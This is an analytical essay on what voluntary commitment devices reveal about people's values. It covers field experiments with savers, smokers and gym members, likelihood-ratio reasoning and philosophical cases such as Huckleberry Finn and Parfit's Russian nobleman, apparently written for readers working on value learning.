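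A learner that used the present-bias formula could not explain why a mildly tempted person would pay to remove the cake. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) points out that, in this formula, an option that someone doesn't choose has no effect on their welfare. The formula therefore predicts that someone who expected to eat the salad would pay nothing to remove the cake.

Some evidence suggests that people do rank menus this way. *Temptation and Self Control* (Dean, 2022) describes an experiment by the economist Séverine Toussaert. For up to an hour, 120 people watched a changing four-digit number and earned $2 each time they reported it correctly when prompted. They could be tempted to give up the pay for one of five prompts to read a stranger's account of an incredible life event. Before the task, about 36% preferred having no access to the story over having the choice,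 and preferred having the choice over having to read it. Random answers would have produced that order about 8% of the time. Of these 43 people, 42 predicted that someone with their ranking would not read the story if given the choice. They resembled the mildly tempted diner, whose struggle doesn't show in what they eat. The share with this ranking fell to 23% when Toussaert also took into account what people would pay to get the menus they preferred.

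The formula implies that combining two menus never produces something worse than both, but Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that this leaves out some kinds of temptation. For example, someone might enjoy cake if it were the only option, but feel so guilty about choosing it over salad that they would rather not have the choice. About 7% of Toussaert's participants ranked their menus in this order, no more than random answers would produce. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptations might add up, so that a table with cake and chips is worse than a table with only one of them.

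### Other reasons to bind oneself

People also restrict themselves for reasons unrelated to temptation. Each such reason makes an untempted person more likely to accept the restriction, which lowers the restriction's likelihood ratio as evidence of temptation.

One such reason is bargaining. Schelling observed that people gain influence over others by restricting their own choices. A buyer may stop haggling if he knows the seller has asked the boss to forbid discounts. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster writes that people even precommit themselves to anger to get their way, and that he came to think constitution-makers mostly bind others. Bryan and colleagues imagine someone who commits to going to the opera to keep her husband from a football game. They also report strong evidence from developing countries that people use commitments to deal with spouses, relatives and neighbors.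 A locked savings account, for example, protects money from a brother-in-law as well as from the account's owner.

Knowing who is aware of a restriction helps a learner interpret it. The ban on discounts works only if the buyer hears about it, whereas disconnecting the television works even if nobody else knows. A learner can infer less from secrecy about the savings account, because people hiding money from a relative will also keep quiet. Knowing whether the owner also locks up money that no relative could reach would be more useful.

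People who want to impress others also need an audience, so private commitments like the locked liquor cabinet help rule out this motive. However, Dean raises the possibility that people are signaling to themselves. Someone might sign up for a six o'clock exercise class mainly to feel like a disciplined person, even without telling anyone.

Other people restrict their options to avoid the effort of deciding. A diner facing forty dishes may ask for a shorter menu without being tempted by any of them. This diner should be happy with a list of four that includes cake, whereas a diner tempted by cake wants it removed and may not mind the other thirty-nine dishes. Shopping habits are similarly ambiguous. Bryan and colleagues note that people may buy toilet paper in bulk just to save trips, but may buy a single candy bar instead of a box to stop themselves from eating more. They conclude that the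 terms of an arrangement don't show whether it is a commitment device, and that researchers have to examine the motive too.

Many restrictions also come with a benefit. A loan forces the borrower to make regular payments, but it provides cash now, which is usually why people borrow. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that naive people may join restrictive organizations because earlier members have done well there. Someone could choose an employer because its staff retire comfortably, without looking for a rule that makes employees save.

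Finally, people can restrict themselves by mistake. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner, Rachel, who agrees to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. She values the run at $500 and expects $200 worth of discomfort, but thinks that she will exaggerate the discomfort once she is running. The discomfort turns out to be as bad as $700. She keeps running to avoid the penalty, and ends up $200 worse off than if she had signed nothing and walked. Bryan and colleagues find this kind of error plausible, because the memory of pain fades and people probably judge the discomfort of running better while they run. Rachel would have signed the same contract if her estimate had been right, so her signature doesn't show whether it was. Signing again after several runs would be better evidence, since by then she would know what she was agreeing to.

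Precommitment may not require foresight. Researchers have observed it in animals, and *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) describes a computer model that precommits without explicitly predicting a change of mind. The model combines many simple learners that discount the future at different rates. Together they prefer the larger, later reward when both rewards are far off but switch to the smaller, sooner one when it is close, so they avoid getting close to it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish say nobody knows how far human precommitment depends on insight. A commitment may therefore show only what someone prefers at a distance from temptation, not a considered judgment about how to live.

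### Hard and soft commitments

Bryan and colleagues call a commitment hard if breaking it has real economic consequences, and soft if the consequences are mainly psychological. A savings account that cancels the interest when its owner misses a monthly payment is a hard commitment, while an ordinary account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation" is a soft one. Many commitments fall in between, and the hardest remove an option completely.

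The menu argument works best for hard commitments. A soft commitment, such as a label on an account, leaves the owner free to spend the money on anything, so under the usual theory it should make no difference. Bryan and colleagues find little satisfactory theory of soft commitments, although these seem to be more common than hard ones. Soft commitments are usually weaker evidence, because someone with no wish to save could add the label on a whim and lose nothing, but would lose money in the account with the penalty.

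A severe penalty is harmless to someone who was never going to incur it. A lifelong teetotaler could stake $1,000 on staying sober for a year and feel safe. The same stake from someone who drinks every night is much better evidence of a struggle, so a learner has to account for how the person behaved before the commitment.

People can't always get a hard commitment when they want one. Schelling wrote that the law enforces promises to other people but not vows to oneself. In the United States in 1982, someone could ask a weight-loss camp to keep them until they reached their target, but the camp had to release them as soon as they asked to leave. Schelling suggested joining the army as a way around this, because the army has its own interest in holding recruits to their contracts. A soft commitment may therefore be the strongest one available to someone who is entirely serious.

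### Why people leave their options open

Because commitments are hard to get, their absence is only weak evidence of what people want. In the liquor cabinet example, 10% of the people who wanted to stop locked the cabinet, compared with 1% of those who were pretending. Leaving it unlocked therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which barely changes the odds. Laibson (2015) notes in *Why don’t present-biased agents make commitments?* that even in experiments designed to offer commitments, usually only a minority of people accept them.

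Naive people, who don't recognize their own present bias, see no need to bind themselves, but Laibson calculates that sophisticated people, who do recognize it, will often refuse too. In his example, a sophisticated person with a present bias of β = 0.7 has a one-hour task to do that takes more effort on some days than on others. The effort is equivalent to losing between $0 and $40, with an average of $20. Each day of delay costs $5, roughly what a typical household loses per day by putting off joining a retirement plan with employer contributions.

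A binding deadline would make her do the task on the first day, however busy she was, at an average cost of $20. Without one, she can wait for an easier day. She will wait too long, but by Laibson's formulas her effort and delay will still cost only about $16 in total, compared with $15 for a person with no present bias. She should therefore refuse even a free deadline, although she knows she will procrastinate.

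If delay cost $15 a day instead, by the same formulas the deadline would be worth only about $1.30 to her, so a $5 set-up cost would deter her. If she were partly naive and thought her β was 0.85, she would expect a benefit of about four cents.

Strotz suggested that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities keeps people from precommitting more often. An experiment that Dean ran with a colleague supports this. They offered 124 people contracts for solving addition problems. One contract paid 20 cents for 20 problems, another paid 40 cents for 50, and a flexible contract allowed either. About 35% preferred flexibility, and only 6% preferred commitment. Of the people who valued having the 20-problem option, 37% used it, compared with 9% of the rest.

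The timing of an offer also matters. In the model Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe, very impulsive people refuse to commit when the temptation is close, but their interest rises steeply as the delay before the temptation grows. More patient people are largely indifferent to the delay. If the shop offers at nine in the evening to block wine orders, the drinkers who most need the block may turn it down, and a learner should give their refusal less weight than one made on Sunday morning.

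## How reliable voluntary commitments are in field experiments

The menu argument assumes that people understand the restrictions they accept, and accept only the ones they want. Economists have tested this by offering commitments to savers, smokers and gym members, then recording who accepted and how they behaved afterward. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 such studies, in which take-up averaged 37% for contracts with a penalty and 45% for arrangements that removed an option. To judge how strongly acceptance indicates that people want a restriction, a value learner also needs an estimate of how much more often they accept restrictions they want than ones they don't.

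### Savers and smokers in the Philippines

Some of the most favorable evidence comes from a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 of the bank's current and former clients a savings account that stayed locked until it reached a date or balance the client had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so clients with no use for the lock had little reason to open one. Of the 710, 202 (28%) opened the account, and 167 of them also bought a money box that only the bank could unlock.

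After a year, savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the locked account than in a control group. That is a large difference relative to their previous average balance of about 500 pesos, but the estimate is imprecise. Another group got the same visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of a locked account, and the average difference from that group could easily be due to chance. The share of clients whose savings rose is a better measure because a few large savers can't distort it. The offer increased this share by about 10 percentage points compared with the control group and about 6 points compared with encouragement alone.

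Before making the offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked clients to choose between 200 pesos today and 300 pesos in a month, then between the same sums in six and seven months. Some clients chose the 200 pesos today but preferred to wait for the 300 when both dates were months away, as present bias predicts. Women who answered this way were about 16 points more likely to open the account than otherwise similar women. Since 31% of women accepted on average, this implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.6 in favor of present bias. For men, the gap was under 5 points and could have been due to chance.

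The clients' decisions once they could withdraw their money are more persuasive. By the end of the year, 110 of the accounts with a chosen date had matured, and in 109 of them the clients left their money in for another term. By then they knew what it was like to have savings they couldn't touch. However, half of all the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos (about $2), and leaving so small a sum in place takes little resolve.

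Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher commitment with the same bank. Its marketers approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals. After six months, clients took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Eighty-three (11%) signed up. Their deposits averaged about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time, and 66% of them lost the money.

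The marketers had already asked these smokers whether they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, so we can calculate a likelihood ratio from real data. About 71 of the 576 who wanted to stop signed (12.3%), compared with about 12 of the 205 who didn't want to (5.9%). The ratio is 2.1, far below the 10 we assumed for the cellar key. The true ratio may be higher, because answers to a quick street survey are unreliable and errors in them pull the ratio towards 1. But it is odd that about a dozen people who hadn't said they ever wanted to stop smoking signed a contract to forfeit money if they smoked.

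Signing may have been too easy, since the minimum opening deposit was 50 pesos, or $1, and 90% of clients paid exactly that. Clients who went on to pass the test made 21 deposits on average, while those who failed made 7. Some of those who failed had probably relapsed early and saw no point in adding money they were going to lose, so the deposits may partly reflect success rather than determination. An observer would still have learned much more from the deposits than from the signature alone.

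The high failure rate is weak evidence that the signers were insincere, because most people who sincerely try to stop smoking fail, with or without a contract. In the control group, between 9% and 15% of smokers passed a surprise test after a year, depending on how one counts people who weren't tested. Bryan and colleagues cite estimates that at most 7% of attempts to quit in the United States succeed in a given year, although about 70% of smokers say they want to quit.

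On the same surprise test, with no money at stake, smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Giné and colleagues conclude that the commitment produced lasting change. (Karlan was president of stickK, the contract website whose sales Caplan treated as a test, and Zinman was on its advisory board.) But in the largest round of the study, if we count everyone who missed the test as a smoker, about 15 more people in the group with the offer passed than would have at the control group's rate, and only 9 of the 49 signers passed. So binding the signers can explain at most 9 of the 15 extra passes. The rest were due either to chance or to smokers who turned the contract down but were spurred on by the offer, a possibility that Giné and colleagues mention. If the offer did have that effect, refusing a contract is very poor evidence that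 someone doesn't want to quit.

### Gym members who signed both ways

The bank's clients could commit themselves only to save more or smoke less, so nobody could tell how many would have signed a contract to do the opposite. Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest contracts to visit more and contracts to visit less. In one question, members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited on at least 12 days over the next four weeks. In another, the alternative to the guaranteed $80 was $80 only if they visited on 11 days or fewer. Most members also answered such questions for thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

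| Threshold | Accepted the contract to go at least this often | Accepted the contract to go less often | Accepted the second, among those who accepted the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Accepting one of these contracts makes sense as a way of controlling oneself, but accepting both at the same threshold does not. Yet nearly half of those who accepted the contract to go more also accepted the one to go less. People who accepted either contract were more likely than average to accept the other.

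Carrera and colleagues considered three possible reasons why members accepted contracts to go to the gym less, and none seems to explain much. Members seem to have understood the contracts, since those who expected to visit often thought they would succeed under a contract to go more and fail under a contract to go less. Inattention explains little, because only 3.5% failed an attention check, and leaving out everyone who failed any such test reduced demand for the contracts to go less only from 31% to 30%. The third possibility was that members accepted contracts that wouldn't affect them, as someone who never goes to the gym could safely promise to stay away. This doesn't explain much either, because members who expected to exceed the limit by two or even four visits were almost as likely to accept it as everyone else.

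The study also measured self-control problems without using the contracts. Suppose a member expects to visit 8 times. An extra $1 per visit should then be worth about $8 to them. If they would give up $10 for it, they must value the push to go more often at $2. On average, members valued this push at about $1.78 for each additional visit. They therefore seem to have known that they would go less than they wanted to, but they underestimated the problem, predicting 11.5 visits without any payment and making 7.2.

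Members whose valuation of a push to visit more often was one standard deviation above average were only about 3 percentage points more likely to accept a contract to do so. The difference should be larger if people accept contracts because they know they need a push. Members who overestimated their future visits the most were also slightly more likely to accept, which suggests that some accepted because they expected to meet the target easily.

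Before asking any of these questions, Carrera and colleagues had shown some randomly chosen members a graph of their own past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This made members more realistic and raised the value they put on a push to go more. But the share who accepted the contracts to go more fell by 8 percentage points, from 52%. This makes sense because the contract pays all or nothing, and someone who has just been reminded how often they stay home will worry about losing the $80. Laibson's procrastinator, who should refuse even a free deadline, has a similar reason to decline.

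### How noise weakens a signature

To explain the double signing, Carrera and colleagues assume that people misjudge what a contract is worth to them, by amounts that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In one version of their model, the probability that someone accepts a contract that is really worth $10 less to them than the certain payment is

1 / (1 + exp(10/σ)),

where σ measures the typical size of their errors. For a careful person with σ = 2, this is less than 1%. For a careless person with σ = 10, it is about 27%. The careless person is therefore more likely to accept either contract, and so the two go together in the data. This is the softmax formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with α equal to 1/σ. A learner that uses it for daily choices but treats every signature as deliberate is assuming that people stop making mistakes when somebody hands them a contract.

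When few people want a contract, mistaken sign-ups and mistaken refusals don't cancel out. Carrera and colleagues give an example in which 5% of people want a contract and everybody chooses wrongly 10% of the time. Then 4.5% of people sign because they want the contract and 9.5% sign by mistake, so most of the 14% who sign don't want it.

An invented example, chosen to resemble the gym data, shows how this affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose a fifth of members accept any contract, while the others accept 90% of the contracts they want and 10% of those they don't. Suppose also that nobody wants a contract that keeps them out of the gym.

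| What the member does | Probability if they want a push | Probability if they don't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the contract to go more | 0.92 | 0.28 | 3.3 |
| Accepts it and refuses the opposite contract | 0.65 | 0.07 | 9 |
| Accepts both contracts | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.3 |

If a third of gym members want a push to go, 49% will accept a contract to go more, 28% will accept a contract to go less, and 23% will accept both. The observed figures for the 12-visit contracts were 49%, 31% and about 21%. Signing a contract to go more may therefore raise the odds that someone wants a push by only a factor of three, and hardly at all if the same person would also have signed the opposite contract.

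In the example, refusing the opposite contract makes the signature much stronger evidence, but in the real data, members who accepted only the contract to go more did not place a higher value on a push to exercise than other members did. This may be partly because the valuations were also noisy. Taken literally, a third of them implied that the member wanted to exercise less. Still, Carrera and colleagues doubt that removing those who accept both contracts is enough to identify the people who want help.

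Even if a contract changes people's behavior a lot, that doesn't show they were struggling with self-control beforehand. The researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random to some members, whether or not they had wanted it. It added about 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and 4.0 for those who hadn't. People respond to $80 even without such a struggle.

The results from this one gym may not generalize far, because the $80 came from the researchers and people may think harder about their own money or about larger sums. A laboratory study, *Conquering the inner couch potato*, found that people who committed themselves more often in a task that required effort also did so more often in one that required waiting, with a correlation of about 0.35. The tendency to accept commitments therefore seems to be a stable trait rather than random, but that trait could be a habit of accepting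 whatever is offered.

### Savers who chose the wrong penalty

Some people who want to restrain themselves still sign a bad contract. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and offered half of them an account that required regular deposits. Those who opened one chose their own deposit schedule and the penalty for missing it, which went to charity. Of those offered the account, 27% opened it. By the date each person had set for their goal, the control group had saved an average of 27 pesos, and the offer had raised average savings by 429 pesos.

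That average combines two very different groups, since most clients either completed their plan or stopped right after the opening deposit. 55% defaulted, which cost them about a day's wages. John argues that bad luck can't easily explain this pattern, because illnesses and lost jobs would have interrupted people at various points in their plans, but more than half of the defaults came immediately after the account opened.

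John's preferred explanation is that many clients were partly naive and chose a penalty that was too small. The earlier exercise example, with a present bias of β = 0.5, shows how this can happen. On the day, the person values exercise at −2, so only a fine larger than 2 will make them go. If they believe their β is 0.7, they expect to value exercise at −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4, and a fine of 1 seems more than enough. They sign, stay home and pay the fine, whereas a sophisticated person would have insisted on a larger fine or avoided the contract.

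The data fit this reasonably well. Clients who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to open an account, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. A learner can therefore infer something about a person's self-knowledge, as well as their goal, from the size of the penalty they choose.

A default is still hard to interpret. Someone who wanted to save but misjudged how large a penalty they needed would choose a small one and soon stop saving. So would someone who agreed only because a friendly marketer was at the door, a possibility John also discusses. The first person's contract gives a learner good evidence of a wish to save, but the second person's gives very little. John also offered clients the account again for a second round, and concludes from their responses that a significant share had signed up by mistake the first time.

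### When the form chooses the terms

The length of a commitment contract can depend on the length the form suggests, so someone who commits to 20 weeks of exercise isn't necessarily more serious than someone who commits to 8. Bhattacharya, Garber and Goldhaber-Fiebert (2015), in *Nudges in Exercise Commitment Contracts*, tested the effect of these suggestions on stickK, where users started 8,809 exercise contracts and signed 74% of them. The website filled in a length of 8, 12 or 20 weeks at random, and users could change it with a mouse click. The average length they signed for was 12.5 weeks when the form suggested 8, 14.0 when it suggested 12, and 18.8 when it suggested 20.

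The average contract lengths differed from the suggested ones, so users weren't just accepting the number in the box. But a learner that ignored the suggestions would conclude that people in the 20-week group were 50% more committed than those in the 8-week group, when the groups differed only in the suggestion they were randomly assigned. The longer suggestion did get people to exercise a little more. Users reported 4.3 successful weeks with the 20-week suggestion and 3.2 with the 8-week one, and a referee sometimes confirmed their reports. In both groups, that was only about a quarter of the average length they had signed up for.

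Defaults also affect whether people commit at all. In *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 52.9% of pupils took part in a commitment scheme when they had to opt out of it, compared with 36.2% when they had to opt in. About a third of those enrolled under the opt-out rule were, in effect, there because of the default. Convenience also mattered for Giné and colleagues' smokers, 12% of whom signed when they could hand their deposits to a collector, compared with 4% when they had to take the money to a branch. A learner therefore needs a record of how each commitment was offered, and should give more weight to terms that a person went out of their way to change.

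### Telling informative commitments from noise

The most obvious thing to check about a commitment is whether the person risked or gave up money for it. In the studies that Carrera and colleagues list, take-up of penalty contracts averaged 22% when people risked their own money and 47% when they risked money the researchers had given them. These were different studies of different people, so other things may explain part of the gap. But Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger saw demand drop substantially within a single experiment on tedious work when they charged a small price for commitment. About a third of the rickshaw drivers in Chennai still chose to be paid for sobriety when it meant giving up income, which makes their choice hard to dismiss as politeness or carelessness. A price also deters some people who do want the restraint, so refusal becomes less informative even though acceptance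 becomes more so. On stickK, users put money at stake in only 22.7% of the exercise contracts they signed, and a learner shouldn't treat the rest as equally strong evidence.

People also get better at choosing commitments with practice. Carrera and colleagues describe a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which data-entry workers with more time inconsistency were more likely to choose commitment contracts, but only after repeated experience with them. Their first choices seem to have been partly mistakes, so a renewed contract is better evidence than a new one. Failure to renew is harder to interpret, since the person may have found the contract useless or may no longer need it. Only about 6% of the stickK users signed a second exercise contract after the first expired.

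Whether people know how often they have failed before also matters. The gym members who saw their attendance records signed contracts less often, and the link between signing and valuing a push to go was somewhat stronger among them, though still weak. They also continued to accept both contracts to go more and contracts to go less, so the information didn't remove the noise from their choices. Even a commitment with no penalty for breaking it can be informative if someone makes it again after failing. According to a survey that Bryan and colleagues cite, roughly 60% of New Year's resolutions for 2009 repeated ones that had failed in 2008. Those people may have been too optimistic again, but they had learned that the goal was difficult and still wanted to reach it.

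The check that researchers most often leave out is offering people the opposite commitment as well, and a value learner could sometimes add it. A casino's list of people who have asked to be turned away can't show how many of them would have signed anything, because the casino doesn't also offer them a commitment to gamble. An app that limits phone use could ask its users on one day whether they want a daily maximum and on another whether they want a daily minimum. If someone agrees to both, their answers are probably better evidence of how they respond to the app's questions than of how they want to use their phone.

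## Whether the self that binds or the self that acts speaks for the person

A drinker could pass all these checks by giving up the only key, paying the locksmith themselves, renewing the arrangement a year later and turning down a contract to drink more. A learner can then be confident that in the afternoon the drinker wants the cellar locked, and just as confident that at nine in the evening they want wine, because they go out and buy some. The assistant still has to decide which of these preferences to act on.

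Someone who sides with the afternoon can argue in four steps:

1. People bind themselves when they are calm and reflective.
2. Reflection tracks what they endorse.
3. What they endorse is what they value.
4. So binding acts show values better than the acts they prevent.

Besides the three premises, the conclusion requires that people reflect less on the acts they bind themselves against than on their commitments. That is often true of drinking at nine o'clock, but someone can also think a commitment over for a week and then calmly break it.

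### Why endorsement might matter more than desire

The third premise owes most to Frankfurt (1971), who argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* that people differ from other animals in having second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some ordinary desire. He was most interested in people who want a particular desire to move them to act. He compares two drug addicts with the same physical condition, both of whom always give in. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The other has never considered whether he wants the craving to move him. Records of their drug use could be identical, but only the first has a reason to lock the drug away.

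Frankfurt also imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving, to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. He may make sure beforehand that he can't get any. A learner that took this precaution as a sign of addiction would be wrong, but it could correctly infer that he doesn't want to take the drug.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order desires are only more desires. Adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires, and a person might not care which of the second-order desires wins. Frankfurt answered that someone can identify decisively with one desire, so that no further question arises, but Watson found this arbitrary. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles turned to what it takes to identify wholeheartedly with some of these attitudes and not others.

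Watson instead distinguishes desires by where they come from. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without valuing it, because he sees nothing good about doing it. Watson suggests that people's values are the ends and principles they would state, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. He adds that never being inclined to act on a supposed value would count against having it. So even on a theory that favors cool moments, a learner has to consider behavior. If a drinker locks the cellar every Sunday but never hesitates over a bottle, the learner should treat the locking as weaker evidence that he values staying sober.

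*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that Watson's account has its own regress. If a person's stated values are to outrank their desires, there should be some reason to think those values are rational, and Watson gives no test for this.

Amartya Sen similarly proposed in 1977 that people can rank whole sets of preferences. The drinker might act on a preference for wine over tea while wishing they preferred tea. He also distinguished between concern for others that affects one's own welfare and commitment, in which a person knowingly chooses something worse for themselves. Messerli and Reuter draw on this distinction to argue that people who help with the furniture while rating the lake higher aren't being unreasonable.

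The economist Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, separates manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those that people's behavior reveals, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. True preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for making a choice. Harsanyi thinks only true preferences should count when we judge what is good for someone, but he still insists that the final standard must come from the person's own preferences, not someone else's idea of a good life.

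Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, applied a later version of this distinction to drug addiction. If an addict decides after careful thought to break the habit, and shows he is serious by, for example, seeking medical help, we should accept this as his real preference even if he rarely resists the drug. That is close to the thesis about commitments. But if an addict considers the facts just as carefully and decides to continue, Harsanyi accepts that as his real preference too. In both cases, the decision has authority because of the careful thought behind it. Seeking help or signing a contract is only a manifest preference, which can rest on a mistake like any other.

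### People don't always bind themselves calmly

The first premise, that people bind themselves calmly and indulge on impulse, is often false. Some of the savers in John's study may have signed only to please a marketer, and people swear off drink when they are hungover or have just argued with their family. People can also indulge calmly, as when someone orders seven bottles on a Sunday morning.

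This premise is the easiest to repair, because a learner can often find out when and how a person made a commitment. If someone made a pledge while hungover on New Year's morning, the learner could give it less weight and ask again a week later. If the person confirms the pledge then, the hangover can no longer be the reason for it.

### Huckleberry Finn's resolution

A calm, confirmed resolution can still be a bad guide. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a white boy drifting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) recounts how Jim, excited at being nearly free, describes his plan to buy his wife and children out of slavery, or to have an abolitionist steal them. Huck's conscience torments him for helping Jim, and he resolves to paddle ashore and turn him in. Two armed slave hunters stop Huck and ask whether the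 man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He goes back to the raft feeling he has done wrong.

Later Huck writes a note telling Jim's owner where to find him, then tears it up, although he believes he will go to hell for it. An assistant that ranked Huck's commitment above his lapse would have sent the note.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck's sympathy for Jim defeated a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In Clarke's summary, she holds that Huck has come to perceive Jim as a person like himself, though he has never consciously concluded this, and that he deserves praise for acting on this perception. She argues more generally, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), that people are sometimes more rational when they act against their better judgment than when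 they follow it. If Arpaly is right, Huck's failure to speak reveals more about him than his resolution does.

Clarke replies that Huck's sympathy isn't reliable either. Near the end of the book, Huck helps Tom Sawyer turn Jim's escape from a locked cabin into a weeks-long game. They hide a piece of candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked. They also fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Even in the earlier episode, Huck pities the stranger who might lose Jim's children rather than the children. Clarke thinks Huck needed to deliberate more, because only conscious thought could have made him question slavery. Instead, after lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest.

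Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck's better side is unthinking. Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience", and Holton argues that Huck can already recognize the promptings of his heart as moral. If so, Huck has moral views on both sides, and his resolution expresses only one of them. *Multiplicity Self Narrative and Akrasia* (2014) argues that someone can hold two best judgments at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and act on the narrower one. That would often favor commitments. At nine, the drinker may judge that wine is best for tonight and also that tea is best considering the coming year. But a commitment needn't express the more comprehensive judgment. Huck's resolution, for example, left out nearly everything he had learned about Jim on the river.

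Huck's case therefore counts against the second premise. He does reflect, but with rules he absorbed from a slave-owning town and has never examined. Unjust laws create the same difficulty for a learner that studies whole populations. Watson anticipated this problem. He describes people who feel guilty at the thought of divorce only because of their upbringing, though they see no reason to stay married. Such attitudes resemble values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they violate them, but Watson doesn't count them as values.

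### A commitment to starve

A woman with anorexia might calmly ask a flatmate, after long thought, to lock the kitchen. She gives up money to do it, tells nobody else, and renews the arrangement every month. Sometimes she gets so hungry that she eats. Her commitment has every feature that made the drinker's key convincing, so the four-step argument implies that these meals are lapses from what she values. But it would be terrible for an assistant to help keep the kitchen locked.

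Harsanyi could reply that her commitment doesn't express a true preference, because she may be wrong about her body or the danger she is in, and her illness may prevent her from thinking clearly. He also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, which come from inner compulsion or self-deception. An example is a neurotic person's apparent preference for washing their hands dozens of times a day.

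The reply seems correct, but a learner can't apply it by studying the commitment alone. It also needs information about anorexia. Harsanyi also mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. Harsanyi treats this as a considered judgment that others should respect. Freud and the woman both deny themselves something their bodies badly need, and both might be able to recite the medical facts. The difference must lie in what the illness does to her judgment. One way to check is to see whether she still defends the rule when she is well nourished, since starvation itself affects how people think. Until then, her doctors have better evidence about her interests than the commitment she signed.

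### When a moral code reverses what people profess

A moral code, unlike an illness, could distort the commitments of a whole community. The blogger Ben Hoffman uses the term "preference inversion" for cases where threats train people to profess, and even to feel, the reverse of what is good for them. His main example is a religious upbringing that treats sexual desire as simply bad. A rule against sex before marriage can serve the people who follow it if it helps them form happy marriages, and Hoffman thinks some communities, such as the Amish, have such rules. A code that condemns desire itself has no such justification. People raised under it may sincerely vow to abstain, break the vow and bitterly regret it. Hoffman reports that some, more often women, still find sex difficult after they marry, when the code suddenly permits it.

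Suppose that 20% of the people for whom celibacy is a good life take a vow of celibacy, compared with 2% of everyone else. Taking the vow is then evidence that celibacy is good for that person, with a likelihood ratio of 10. In a community that teaches everyone to be ashamed of desire, 20% of both groups might take the vow. The ratio would fall to 1, and the vow would no longer be evidence either way. Renewing it wouldn't help, because the same shame would produce both vows.

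Hoffman relies mostly on evolutionary reasoning and anecdotes, so it is unclear how common such codes are. He also measures what is good for people largely by their interests as living organisms, including reproduction, which would make almost any celibate person look inverted. Watson offers a fairer test. He describes one man who sees a good deal to be said for sex but decides that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, and another who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees nothing in their favor. Both might take the same vow, but if a learner asked what it required them to give up, the first would say something good and the second would say he loses nothing. The second man's answer doesn't prove that anyone threatened him, but it is a reason to look into how he came to his view.

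### The Russian nobleman

The problems discussed so far come from poor reflection, but the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which the reflection may be perfectly good. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

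Suppose that in middle age, after years of honest thought, he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document. The young man endorsed giving the land away, and the older man endorses keeping it. The third premise implies that each values what he endorses, but it doesn't determine which of them speaks for the whole life. The young man tried to settle this in advance by disowning his later self, but the older man could disown his younger self in the same way.

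The drinker's case is easier because their two views alternate. According to Watson, a sign that a desire has only colored someone's judgment is that they disagree with that judgment both before and after. A drinker who agrees with the lock on Tuesday afternoon, disagrees that night and agrees again on Wednesday fits this description. The nobleman changes his mind once and never changes it back. His document is excellent evidence of what he valued when he signed it, but poor evidence of what he values 20 years later. His wife's promise may still bind her, but that depends on what she owes the young man, which a learner can't determine by estimating the older man's values.

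### Finding the true self where one approves of it

Most people who hear these stories feel sure that the real person is the Huck who follows his heart, the drinker who makes the resolution and the hungry woman who eats. The side that seems real is sometimes the reflective one and sometimes the impulsive one, but it is always the one that most listeners approve of.

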